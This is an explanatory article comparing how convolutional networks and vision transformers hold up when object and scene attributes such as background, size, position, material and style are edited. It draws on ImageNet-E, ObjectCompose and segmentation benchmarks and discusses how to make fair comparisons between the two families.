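# Convolutional networks and vision transformers under changes in scene and object attributes

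## The two kinds of network and how their sensitivity is measured

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks, which led the field through the 2010s, or vision transformers, which were adapted from language processing in 2020. Both learn from large collections of photographs, and both make mistakes when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar way, such as a bus made of wood, a dog that fills a twentieth of the frame, or a cup seen from above. Researchers disagree about whether one family makes fewer of these mistakes and, if so, whether its architecture is the reason.

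Most of the evidence involves ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. "ImageNet accuracy" below means the share of its 50,000 validation photographs for which a network's top prediction is correct.

### Convolution

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across that grid. The filter is a grid of weights, often only 3 by 3. At every stop the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath it, adds the products and writes the total into the matching cell of a new grid. For a single colour channel:

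y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b), summed over a and b from −1 to 1

Here x is the input grid, w holds the nine weights and y is the output. Training sets the weights, so one filter may learn to respond strongly to vertical edges and another to patches of green. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own output grid, called a channel. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to these outputs, classically one that replaces negative totals with zero. The next layer's filters run over all the channels at once.

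The weights do not depend on i or j, so the layer applies the same filter at every position. If a dog moves ten pixels to the right, the responses to it also move ten pixels to the right. This property is called translation equivariance, meaning that the representation shifts with the input. Invariance means that the representation does not change at all, which is roughly what a classifier needs by the end, since the answer is "dog" wherever the dog stands. Many convolutional networks become approximately invariant to translation by averaging each channel over the whole grid just before the final layer. Convolution does not provide similar equivariance to changes in size or rotation.

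The filter is also small, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) calls this assumption locality. A unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, grows only as layers are stacked. Two 3×3 layers cover 5×5 pixels and three cover 7×7. Most networks also shrink the grid along the way, which makes the receptive field grow faster, but they still combine information from opposite corners of a photograph only in late layers.

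Locality and translation equivariance are both examples of inductive bias, a tendency towards some solutions over others that an architecture has before any training.

### Self-attention

A transformer works on a set of vectors and lets each one draw information from all the others. In a vision transformer, each vector stands for a square patch of the image. A layer multiplies every patch's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the patch a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combine them as follows:

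Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the patches, one patch per row. The number in row i and column j of the product QKᵀ is a score for how well the key of patch j matches the query of patch i. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from, so the formula divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key vector. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V gives each patch a weighted average of all the values. A patch showing a dog's ear might take most of its average from the muzzle and the other ear, however far away they are. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each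 with its own matrices.

The two operations differ in where the mixing weights come from. Once training ends, a convolutional filter has the same weights for every image, and each weight belongs to a fixed offset. Attention computes its weights from the content of each image, and any two patches can exchange information within one layer. But the formula doesn't use the patches' positions, so each patch ends up with the same average even if the patches are rearranged. A transformer therefore needs position as an extra input. Attention also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches.

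### ResNet, plain ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt

Four designs account for most of the comparisons. ResNet is the classic convolutional network. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) added shortcut connections, which carry the input of a block of layers around it and add it to the output. The block computes y = F(x) + x, so it only has to learn the correction F. With shortcuts, their 34-layer network made fewer errors on ImageNet than their 18-layer one, whereas without them it made more. Shortcuts also let them extend the network to 152 layers. ResNets mostly use 3×3 filters and halve the grid between stages with filters that move two pixels at a time. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, became the usual baseline.

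*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the plain vision transformer, or plain ViT. It cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224×224 image becomes a grid of 196 patches. To each patch's vector it adds a learned position embedding, which represents the patch's place in the grid. Every patch can then attend to every other in every layer, and the grid stays the same size throughout. At the start of training the position embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. This seems to reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation (measures that limit overfitting), these transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, they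 matched or outperformed the ResNets.

Swin is a transformer that restores much of what the plain ViT dropped from convolutional networks, with local windows and a shrinking grid. The network, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), starts with 4×4-pixel patches and restricts attention to windows of 7×7 patches. A 224×224 image has 3,136 patches at first, so global attention would score nearly ten million pairs; the windows reduce that to about 154,000. The next layer shifts the windows by about half their width so that information can cross the old borders. Between stages, Swin merges each 2×2 group of patches into one, which gives it the same sequence of grid sizes as a ResNet.

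ConvNeXt instead brings transformer design choices into a convolutional network. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) altered a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention. They first changed only the training recipe (the optimiser, schedule, regularisation and augmentation, which randomly alters the training images), and ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Moving computation between stages to match Swin's proportions raised it to 79.4%, and cutting the input image into non-overlapping patches raised it to 79.5%. They then widened the network and switched to depthwise convolution, in which each filter works on a single channel and so mixes information only across space, much as attention's weighted average does. Together, these two changes raised accuracy to 80.5%. Larger 7×7 filters, fewer activation functions, a different kind of normalisation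 and separate layers for shrinking the grid brought it to 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for the Swin of the same size.

The two families overlap in design, which affects what a comparison between them can show. ConvNeXt and Swin both process images locally and in stages of decreasing resolution, so a difference between them is fairly direct evidence about attention versus convolution. A difference between ConvNeXt and a plain ViT could also arise because the ViT attends to the whole image at once or because it keeps a single grid of patches throughout.

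### Datasets and training terms

The standard training set, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It is a subset of ImageNet-21k, which some papers call ImageNet-22k and which has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large dataset, and fine-tuning is a second, usually shorter round that adjusts the network to the target dataset. Linear probing tests what a pretrained network's features already contain by freezing the network and training only one linear layer on top.

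Self-supervised training needs no labels. The masked autoencoder (MAE), for example, learns by reconstructing images from a quarter of their patches. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on captioned images, so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. A CLIP model can then classify images "zero-shot", without training on the target classes, by choosing the class name whose vector is closest to the image's.

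### Appearance and geometry

An attribute change alters one describable property of an object or scene without changing the correct label. For example, a red bus repainted blue is still a bus. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides these changes into two groups that are also useful well outside its benchmark. Appearance attributes describe how things look. The benchmark edits the colour and material of objects and the weather and style of whole images, but texture, lighting and background also belong in this group. Geometry attributes describe an object's spatial properties. The benchmark covers size and position, and this group also includes rotation and viewpoint.

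It is useful to separate the groups because the proposed effects of architecture on them differ. Locality might push a network towards relying on texture, which is part of appearance, while weight sharing ought to help it handle changes in position. A network could do well on one group and badly on the other, and a single robustness score would not show the difference.

Occlusion, where something else covers part of the object, fits neither group neatly. It is closest to geometry because it depends on how the scene is arranged, but it also removes information, which a change of position does not always do.

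### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose a network labels a share A₀ of the original images correctly and a share A₁ of the changed ones. The accuracy drop is the difference in percentage points:

D = A₀ − A₁

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this drop in accuracy for animal photographs in which the researchers edited the background or the object's size, position or rotation. The measure is easy to interpret, since a drop of 15 points means 15 more mistakes per hundred images. But it makes weak networks look more robust than they are, because a network that starts at 40% accuracy cannot lose more than 40 points.

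Retained performance is a ratio:

R = P₁ / P₀

P is the task's score, measured before (P₀) and after (P₁) the change. Yin and colleagues study semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, and they score it by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over classes. They call the ratio mR. In their appearance tests, they measure P₀ on copies of the original photographs that the editing software reconstructed without changing any attribute, so that artifacts from the software do not count against the network. Reconstruction alone had a small effect, at least on average, lowering mIoU from 84.4 to 83.2 across 13 models on one of their two datasets.

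The third measure is the share of conserved correct predictions, or PCCP:

C = (images right both before and after the change) / (images right before it)

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) compared ConvNeXt with Swin on computer-rendered scenes. Networks trained on photographs make many mistakes on rendered images whatever the object's pose or size, and one network may handle rendered images better than another. So Ruiz and colleagues chose an easy reference condition for each attribute, kept only the cases that a network classified correctly under that condition, and counted how many stayed correct as the attribute changed. They treated an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

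An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two networks classify the same 100 images before and after a change:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original images | 80 | 60 |
| Right on the changed images | 64 | 46 |
| Right on both | 56 | 45 |
| Accuracy drop | 16 points | 14 points |
| Retained performance | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Conserved correct predictions | 0.70 | 0.75 |

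Network B looks more robust by accuracy drop, A by retained performance, and B again by conserved correct predictions (PCCP). The second reversal comes from eight images that A got wrong at first and right after the change. Retained performance counts these gains but PCCP doesn't, so retained performance can never be lower than PCCP on the same images.

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing*, tested the convolutional OCRNet and the transformer SegFormer on twelve appearance edits. OCRNet's average score fell from 75.3 to 59.2, and SegFormer's from 79.5 to 63.1. OCRNet lost slightly fewer points (16.1 against 16.4), but SegFormer kept a slightly larger share of its score (0.794 against 0.786), so the two measures rank the networks differently. These differences are probably too small to support either ranking.

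The three measures mean little without the network's accuracy, because a network that outputs "dog" for every picture would get a perfect result on all of them.

### Why ResNet-50 against a ViT is a poor test

Many early comparisons set a ResNet-50 against a plain ViT and attributed the difference to attention. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, point out that this usually disadvantages the convolutional network, because ViTs use more advanced training recipes and have design elements, such as layer normalisation, that ResNet lacks.

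The training recipe alone can make a large difference to both accuracy and sensitivity to attribute changes. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the ResNet-50 architecture and improved only its training, with a longer schedule, a different optimiser and loss function, and stronger augmentation. ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.3% with the original recipe to 80.4%. In the attribute-change tests by Li and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 15.7 points on average, a small plain ViT lost 13.2, and a ResNet-50 trained with heavier augmentation lost 11.8, so the ViT's advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 is not clear evidence in favour of attention.

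Differences in training data and model size can also distort comparisons between the two kinds of network. Pinto, Torr and Dokania, in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticise earlier work that compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. Models can also differ greatly in computation. A ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiply-add operations per image, while a base-size ViT needs over 17 billion. Matching the number of parameters does not ensure equal computation. Pinto and colleagues give the example of two large ViTs with about 305 million parameters each, where the one with smaller patches needs four times the computation.

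A fair test therefore needs a convolutional network and a transformer with similar size, computation, training data and ImageNet accuracy. Equal starting accuracy also means that accuracy drop and retained performance must rank the two networks the same way, though PCCP can still rank them differently. ConvNeXt made good pairs possible, and the table lists some from Ruiz and colleagues and Vishniakov and colleagues.

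| Pair | Training data | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T / Swin-T | ImageNet-1k | 28 / 28 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 82.1 / 81.2 | Ruiz and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-B / Swin-B | ImageNet-1k | 89 / 88 | 15.4 / 15.4 | 83.8 / 83.5 | Ruiz and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L / Swin-L | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 198 / 197 | 34.4 / 34.5 | 86.6 / 86.3 | Ruiz and colleagues |
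| ConvNeXt-B / ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 89 / 87 | 15.4 / 17.5 | 85.5 / 85.5 | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-B / ViT-B | 400 million captioned images (CLIP) | 89 / 87 | 15.4 / 17.5 | 66.3 / 67.0 (zero-shot) | Vishniakov and colleagues |

The matching is not perfect. When Wightman and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was only about 0.1 points, so the 0.9-point gap in the first row is probably real. Vishniakov and colleagues used networks that others had trained, and they say they could not control the number or quality of the images each was trained on.

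The training recipe is the hardest thing to match, because it is not clear what counts as a match. ConvNeXt's recipe is close to Swin's, which makes them a good pair to compare. But Wightman and colleagues warn that even an identical recipe can favour one architecture, since the best settings for one may not be the best for another. Pinto and colleagues note that cutting back a ViT's training to suit an older convolutional network, from 300 passes through the data to 100 and with much less augmentation, makes it perform significantly worse than it should. They preferred to train every network with its own best recipe. That is a sensible way to find out which finished network is more robust, but it cannot separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the recipe.

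## Tests on edited photographs

Editing a photograph is the most direct way to change one attribute without changing the others. Older tests cut out an object and pasted it onto another background. This left visible seams, so a wrong answer might be due more to the seam than to the background. Since 2023, several groups have made such edits with diffusion models, a common kind of image generator. The most useful results for comparing convolutional networks with transformers come from ImageNet-E and ObjectCompose, which test classification, and Pascal-EA and COCO-EA, which test segmentation.

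### How ImageNet-E edits a photograph

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To train one, researchers mix each photograph x₀ with random noise ε in varying amounts:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The factor ᾱ_t shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows, so x_t ranges from a nearly clean photograph to nearly pure noise. The model learns to estimate ε from x_t and can use that estimate to compute the slightly cleaner x_{t−1}. To edit an existing photograph, the software adds a moderate amount of noise and the model removes it, which keeps the layout but redraws the details.

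Li and colleagues start from a photograph and a mask that marks the object's pixels. They change the object's size, position or rotation in four steps:

1. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of an image, erases the object and paints over the hole. This leaves the background alone.
2. The software computes a new place for each of the object's pixels. To shrink the object, it moves each pixel from p to c + s(p − c), where c is the object's centre and s is the scale. To move the object, it shifts every pixel by the same random offset and keeps the whole object inside the frame. To rotate it, it multiplies the coordinates by a rotation matrix with a random angle.
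3. The software adds noise to the background image, up to step t = 25.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise one step at a time. After each step the software pastes in the object with a matching amount of noise:

x_{t−1} = M ⊙ o_{t−1} + (1 − M) ⊙ b_{t−1}

Here o is the noisy object, b is the partly denoised background, M is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Pasting at every noise level lets the model fit the surroundings to the object. Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how far each set of images was from real photographs (lower is closer). Their edits scored 32.6, and simple pasting scored 50.6.

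For background edits the object stays where it is. The software adds noise up to step 50 and restores the original object after every denoising step, so only the surroundings change. To control how busy the surroundings look, Li and colleagues use the Fourier transform F, which breaks an image down into waves of different frequencies. Their complexity score adds up the amplitudes A of all the waves:

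L = Σ |A(F(x))|

At each step, the software estimates the finished image, calculates which small pixel changes would raise L, and adjusts the background in that direction. A parameter λ sets the strength, with λ = 20 for complex textures and λ = −20 for plainer ones. An adversarial version replaces the complexity score with an image classifier's error, so the diffusion model generates backgrounds that are likely to cause mistakes. Another version puts the object on a random background from a different photograph.

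ImageNet-E applies 11 edits to each of 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes, which makes 47,872 images. Li and colleagues chose animals because their surroundings tend to be less cluttered and because the diffusion model drew people badly. One of the 11 edits is a control with λ = 0, in which the software adds noise and then removes it, with no intended change. The control lowers the accuracy of the seven networks in the next table by 0.7 to 2.0 points, much less than most of the real edits do.

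The control doesn't cover the step that erases the object, though. Yin and colleagues compared ImageNet-E's tool with their own, which fills a smaller hole. They scored how typical each image was of a network's training data. For photographs with resized or moved objects, the scores overlapped with those of the originals by about 83% with ImageNet-E's tool and about 93% with their own. So erasing the object probably adds some difficulty to the size and position tests, although there is no obvious reason why it would hurt one family more than the other.

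### ConvNeXt and Swin on ImageNet-E

The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points. The average covers the ten real edits and leaves out the control.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ViT-B | Swin-S | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer background | 7.30 | 6.42 | 5.32 | 5.18 | 4.46 | 4.69 | 3.75 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 8.98 | 8.43 | 7.33 | 6.23 | 6.26 | 4.86 |
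| Adversarial background | 29.92 | 31.12 | 26.60 | 23.50 | 21.44 | 19.83 | 16.49 |
| Background from another photograph | 13.34 | 13.06 | 10.98 | 9.31 | 8.25 | 7.93 | 6.04 |
| Object as large as fits | 2.71 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.75 | 0.99 |
| Object at 10% of the image | 7.25 | 5.37 | 4.00 | 4.21 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 2.25 |
| Object at 8% | 10.51 | 8.59 | 6.30 | 6.29 | 5.04 | 5.18 | 3.36 |
| Object at 5% | 21.26 | 17.37 | 14.51 | 14.16 | 12.34 | 12.76 | 9.47 |
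| Object at 5%, random position | 26.46 | 22.86 | 18.82 | 17.35 | 15.38 | 15.71 | 12.40 |
| Random rotation | 25.12 | 17.13 | 14.95 | 13.42 | 12.60 | 15.78 | 13.01 |
| Average | 15.72 | 13.17 | 11.05 | 10.20 | 8.99 | 9.32 | 7.26 |

ResNet-50 has the largest average drop and ConvNeXt-B the smallest, and both are convolutional networks. Their average drops differ by 8.5 points, about five times the difference between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

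ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B are the closest in size. ConvNeXt-B loses less accuracy on eight of the ten edits, ties with Swin-B on enlarged objects and loses slightly more on rotation. ConvNeXt-T also loses less than Swin-S on eight edits, with little more than half as many parameters. In both pairs, the two networks score about 96% on the unedited photographs, within half a point of each other.

Swin's lead on rotation is less certain than it appears in the table. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B differ by 0.4 points, and with 4,352 photographs, chance alone can easily produce a difference of half a point. Swin-S leads ConvNeXt-T by 2.4 points, but it is the larger network. The results show more clearly that rotation is a relative weakness of ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt-B loses more points when the object is rotated than when it is shrunk and moved, while both Swins and both plain ViTs lose fewer. This can't be a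 general property of convolution, because EfficientNet-B0, an older convolutional network, loses 19.1 points on rotation and 27.9 on position.

The drops in the position row include the effect of shrinking the object. A large object has little room to move, so Li and colleagues shrank each object to 5% of the image before moving it. ConvNeXt-B drops 12.4 points in total, 9.5 of them from shrinking alone. The move itself accounts for the other 2.9 points, compared with 3.0 for Swin-B, 4.3 for ViT-B and 5.2 for ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-B's total drop is smaller than Swin-B's almost entirely because it loses less when objects shrink.

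These results cover only animals, but Li and colleagues repeated two of the edits on 10,919 photographs from 919 classes. Changing the background lowered accuracy by 7.6 points for ConvNeXt-B, 9.1 for Swin-B and 11.1 for ViT-B. Shrinking the object to 5% of the image lowered it by 13.7, 16.2 and 18.5 points, respectively. The three models ranked in the same order on the animal photographs.

### Training data and a second measurement

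Li and colleagues don't list the pretraining data of each network, and extra data could easily account for a gap of two points. A later study makes that explanation unlikely for ConvNeXt and Swin. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) used most of ImageNet-E to test ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT alongside a newer kind of network, which passes information along a scan through the image's patches.

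Four ConvNeXt and Swin networks appear in both studies. Their scores on the unedited photographs differ by at most 0.04 points between the studies, so both groups probably used the same trained weights. Malik and colleagues also report ImageNet accuracies of 83.75% for ConvNeXt-B and 83.08% for Swin-B. These figures are consistent with training on ImageNet-1k alone, since ConvNeXt-B scores above 85% when pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

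The next table gives average drops in accuracy over the eight edits in this second study, calculated from its results. The table leaves out rotation and enlarged objects, where ConvNeXt had no lead.

| Size | ConvNeXt | Swin | VMamba (state space model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 9.5 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Small | 8.2 | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| Base | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 |

ConvNeXt loses less accuracy than the Swin of the same size on every edit at all three sizes, though the smallest gap is less than 0.1 points. The small pair is the most convincing comparison because Swin-S has slightly higher ImageNet accuracy than ConvNeXt-S (82.90% against 82.82%) but still loses 2.8 points more. Both families lose about another 3 points when an object that is already small is moved. VMamba, whose main operation is neither convolution nor attention, comes close to ConvNeXt, so other designs can get most of the same benefit.

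The comparison with plain ViTs is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues say that their ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It has the highest ImageNet accuracy of their networks, 84.4%, but loses 11.9 points on average, more than even the tiny Swin. The extra data doesn't seem to have made up for whatever causes the larger loss. But attention itself can't be the main problem, because in the results of Li and colleagues, ViT-B loses 3.8 points more than ConvNeXt-B and 2.1 points more than Swin-B, which is also a transformer. Swin's local windows and shrinking grid may explain the 2.1-point gap, and so may a difference in training recipe.

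OpenAI trained both convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP on the same captioned images, so they can also be compared on equal data. Li and colleagues tested several of them zero-shot on ImageNet-E. A large ResNet, RN50x16, started at 82.1% and lost 16.8 points on average, while ViT-B/16 started at 80.0% and lost about 19. The still larger RN50x64 lost 14.6 points and ViT-L/14 lost 17.5. In both pairs, though, the transformer lost less on rotation and on enlarged objects, as Swin-S did against ConvNeXt-T. The pairs are also badly matched because the ResNets need several times as much computation as the transformers.

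The adversarial backgrounds depend on the classifier that guided them. Li and colleagues took theirs from OpenAI's guided-diffusion software and don't discuss its architecture. The architecture matters because images designed to fool one network often fool similar networks too. When Malik and colleagues altered pixels to fool one network, the images fooled other networks in the same architecture family more often than networks in other families. Leaving out the adversarial column is therefore safer. Without it, the average drop is 6.24 points for ConvNeXt-B and 7.61 for Swin-B, and 8.15 for ConvNeXt-T and 8.72 for Swin-S. ConvNeXt still leads in both pairs, but its lead is about a fifth smaller in the first and a third smaller in the second.

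### New backgrounds from text prompts

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) replaces the whole background, so it can produce a chosen scene or colour, whereas ImageNet-E can only make a background busier or plainer. A segmentation model finds the object from its class name, and the image generator Stable Diffusion repaints everything outside it to fit a text prompt. The mildest prompt contains only the class name, and the next is an automatic caption of the original photograph. Other prompts specify vivid colours or textures. For each of these two groups, the results below come from the most damaging prompt. The test set has 5,505 photographs from 582 classes. Nearly all the networks have an accuracy above 96% before the backgrounds are changed, because the selection began with photographs that a panel of seven networks, from both families, mostly classified correctly.

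The object must stay intact, and not every editing method achieves this. LANCE (Prabhu et al., 2023) edits the whole image after a language model has changed its caption. *ObjectCompose* masked out the backgrounds of both LANCE's images and the originals, and average accuracy across the seven networks was 71.6% on LANCE's images and 84.4% on the originals. LANCE had damaged the objects, so its results can't show how much the background matters. Without masking, ResNet-50 lost 12.4 points on LANCE's images and Swin-T lost 10.3, but the difference between them could come entirely from the damage.

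*ObjectCompose* concludes that convolutional networks are more robust to new backgrounds than transformers. On a subset of 1,000 photographs, average accuracy over the four kinds of background was 77.0% for ViT-T, 89.2% for Swin-T and 91.1% for ResNet-50. ViT-T has less than a quarter of ResNet-50's parameters, so its result is weak evidence about architecture. ResNet-50's lead over Swin-T is more interesting, because ResNet-50 did much worse than any Swin on ImageNet-E.

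The likely reason is a different training recipe. The state space study tested a ResNet-50 on the same 1,000 photographs and got accuracies within 0.2 points of those in *ObjectCompose*, so the two studies probably used the same network. The state space study's ResNet-50 scores 94.55% on ImageNet-E's unedited photographs. Li and colleagues report the same score for a ResNet-50 trained with heavier augmentation, and 92.69% for their ordinary ResNet-50. If *ObjectCompose* used the network with heavier augmentation, much of ResNet-50's good performance there is due to its training recipe.

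Malik and colleagues also compared ConvNeXt with DeiT, a plain ViT trained with a strong recipe on ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt leads by 6 points on coloured backgrounds when averaged over three sizes of each, but the sizes don't match. The DeiTs are tiny, small and base, while the ConvNeXts are tiny, base and large. The lead is only 2.5 points between the two base-size networks. The table gives drops for that pair and for a ViT-B trained with DINOv2, a self-supervised method that uses 142 million curated images.

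| New background | DeiT-B | ConvNeXt-B | DINOv2 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the class name | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| From a caption | 4.3 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Coloured | 8.3 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Textured | 12.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 |

DeiT-B and ConvNeXt-B do equally well on the realistic backgrounds, which come from class names and captions. ConvNeXt-B is ahead only on the vivid colours and textures, by about 3 points. A model with the same general architecture as DeiT-B but trained with DINOv2 outperforms ConvNeXt-B on textures, although it also has a few extra learned tokens, called registers. Training can also help on ImageNet-E, where masked-autoencoder pretraining reduced ViT-B's average drop to 9.05 points.

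ConvNeXt and Swin show much the same pattern. In the state space study's results on the 1,000 photographs, textured backgrounds lowered the scores of the three ConvNeXts by 8 to 11 points and those of the three Swins by 12 to 14, but backgrounds from class names lowered scores in both families by 2 to 3 points. With so few photographs, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance.

*ObjectCompose* also used 1,127 photographs to test networks trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. ResNet-50 and Swin-T both had 88.55% accuracy on the originals. Coloured backgrounds lowered accuracy by 13.6 points for ResNet-50 and 18.5 for Swin-T, and textured ones lowered it by 17.8 and 20.5. But DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, lost more than Swin-T on both (20.6 and 23.0), so convolutional networks do not always have a smaller drop.

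*ObjectCompose* also includes adversarial backgrounds, made with ResNet-50 as the guiding classifier. ResNet-50's accuracy on them fell to 2%, while ConvNeXt-B scored 42.5% and DeiT-B 34.8%. ConvNeXt-B, which is also convolutional, was still more accurate than DeiT-B, a plain ViT. An adversarial test may well be unfair to the network that guides it without being unfair to that network's whole family.

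### How Pascal-EA and COCO-EA change segmentation images

Segmentation needs more careful edits than classification does. Every pixel has a label, so a change that spills over the edge of an object makes some of the labels wrong. Yin and colleagues designed Pascal-EA and COCO-EA (2026) so that they could reuse the labels of the original photographs. Their software makes the appearance edits as follows:

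1. One model writes a caption of the photograph, and a language model changes one attribute in it. "A white and red train" might become "a white and blue train".
2. The software finds the noise from which Stable Diffusion would regenerate the photograph. It runs the generator twice from that noise, once with the old caption and once with the new one, and copies internal features from the first run into the second to preserve the layout.
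3. For colour and material, the software steers the second run so that the new words affect only the chosen object. Let a be the average share of attention that the object's pixels give to those words. The software adjusts the image to reduce (1 − a)², and then copies everything outside the object from the first run.
4. An add-on called ControlNet feeds the original label map to the generator, which helps to keep every shape in place.

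Size and position edits are simpler. The software shrinks or moves the object together with its labels, and an inpainting model fills only the area the object no longer covers. For these edits, Yin and colleagues measure accuracy on the object alone.

They then discard images that don't match the new caption. They also use UperNet, a convolutional segmentation network, to exclude unreliable pixels from the score. A pixel is unreliable if UperNet's error on it is more than twice or less than half the usual error for its class. Finally, people pick out the best images. Pascal-EA has 805 images for the appearance edits and 848 for the geometry edits, and COCO-EA has 2,879 and 3,034.

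Using a convolutional network as the filter could favour other convolutional networks, because it removes some pixels that are unusually hard for such a network. Yin and colleagues tried two transformers in place of UperNet. These rejected 19 and 23 of 200 Pascal images, compared with 14 for UperNet, and the remaining images were only slightly better in quality. They don't report whether the choice of filter affects the ranking of the tested networks. Any bias probably makes the transformers' advantage look smaller than it is.

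### Transformers keep more of their score when appearance changes

The main measure is retained performance, mR. PSPNet, a convolutional network, scores 76.10 on reconstructed Pascal images. It scores 72.00 after colour edits, 45.14 after material edits, 69.97 after weather edits and 63.83 after style edits. The mean of those four scores is 62.74, so:

mR = 62.74 / 76.10 = 0.82

The table lists the eight conventional networks that Yin and colleagues tested. The first four have convolutional backbones and the last four have transformer backbones. The backbone extracts features from the image, and a decoder turns those features into a label for every pixel.

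| Network | Backbone | Appearance, Pascal-EA | Appearance, COCO-EA | Geometry, Pascal-EA | Geometry, COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| DeepLabV3 (V3+ for geometry) | ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| GCNet | ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| OCRNet | HRNet-48 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Segmenter | ViT-B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
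| SegFormer | MiT-B3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| MaskFormer | Swin-B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Mask2Former | Swin-B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust to changes in appearance. On Pascal-EA, the transformers keep 87 to 91% of their score and the convolutional networks 81 to 86%. Most of this difference comes from two of the four edits, material and style. After material edits, the transformers keep 69 to 74% of their score and the convolutional networks 57 to 64%. After style edits, the transformers keep 90 to 95% and the convolutional networks 82 to 90%. The two families barely differ after colour edits, with every network keeping at least 94%.

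The material edits are also the most debatable. The instructions to the language model give "a wooden cat sculpture" as an example of a cat in a new material, but it is arguable whether a wooden sculpture should still count as a cat. A network's output may therefore be reasonable even if it doesn't label the sculpture as a cat. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that an edit can change more than one attribute, as when changing an object's material to wood also turns it brown.

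Yin and colleagues suggest that the transformers do better because they use attention across the whole image, were pretrained on more data and are larger. Their benchmark can't separate these explanations. Three of the four convolutional networks use a ResNet-50, while MaskFormer and Mask2Former both use a Swin-B, which has more than three times as many parameters. The decoders also differ, and the results don't come with a list of each backbone's pretraining data. Many classification results are hard to interpret because they make essentially the same comparison, between a ResNet-50 and a larger, newer transformer.

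Some individual scores also fit poorly with an explanation based on attention. OCRNet keeps nearly as much of its original score as SegFormer on Pascal-EA (0.861 against 0.873), although it falls further behind on COCO-EA. Mask2Former starts with a much better score than DeepLabV3 on COCO-EA (45.1 against 36.3), but both keep 0.85 of their original score. GCNet, which adds to its ResNet-50 a module that gathers context from the whole image, keeps the smallest share on both datasets. If a lack of global context were the main weakness of convolutional networks, GCNet should do better than PSPNet and DeepLabV3.

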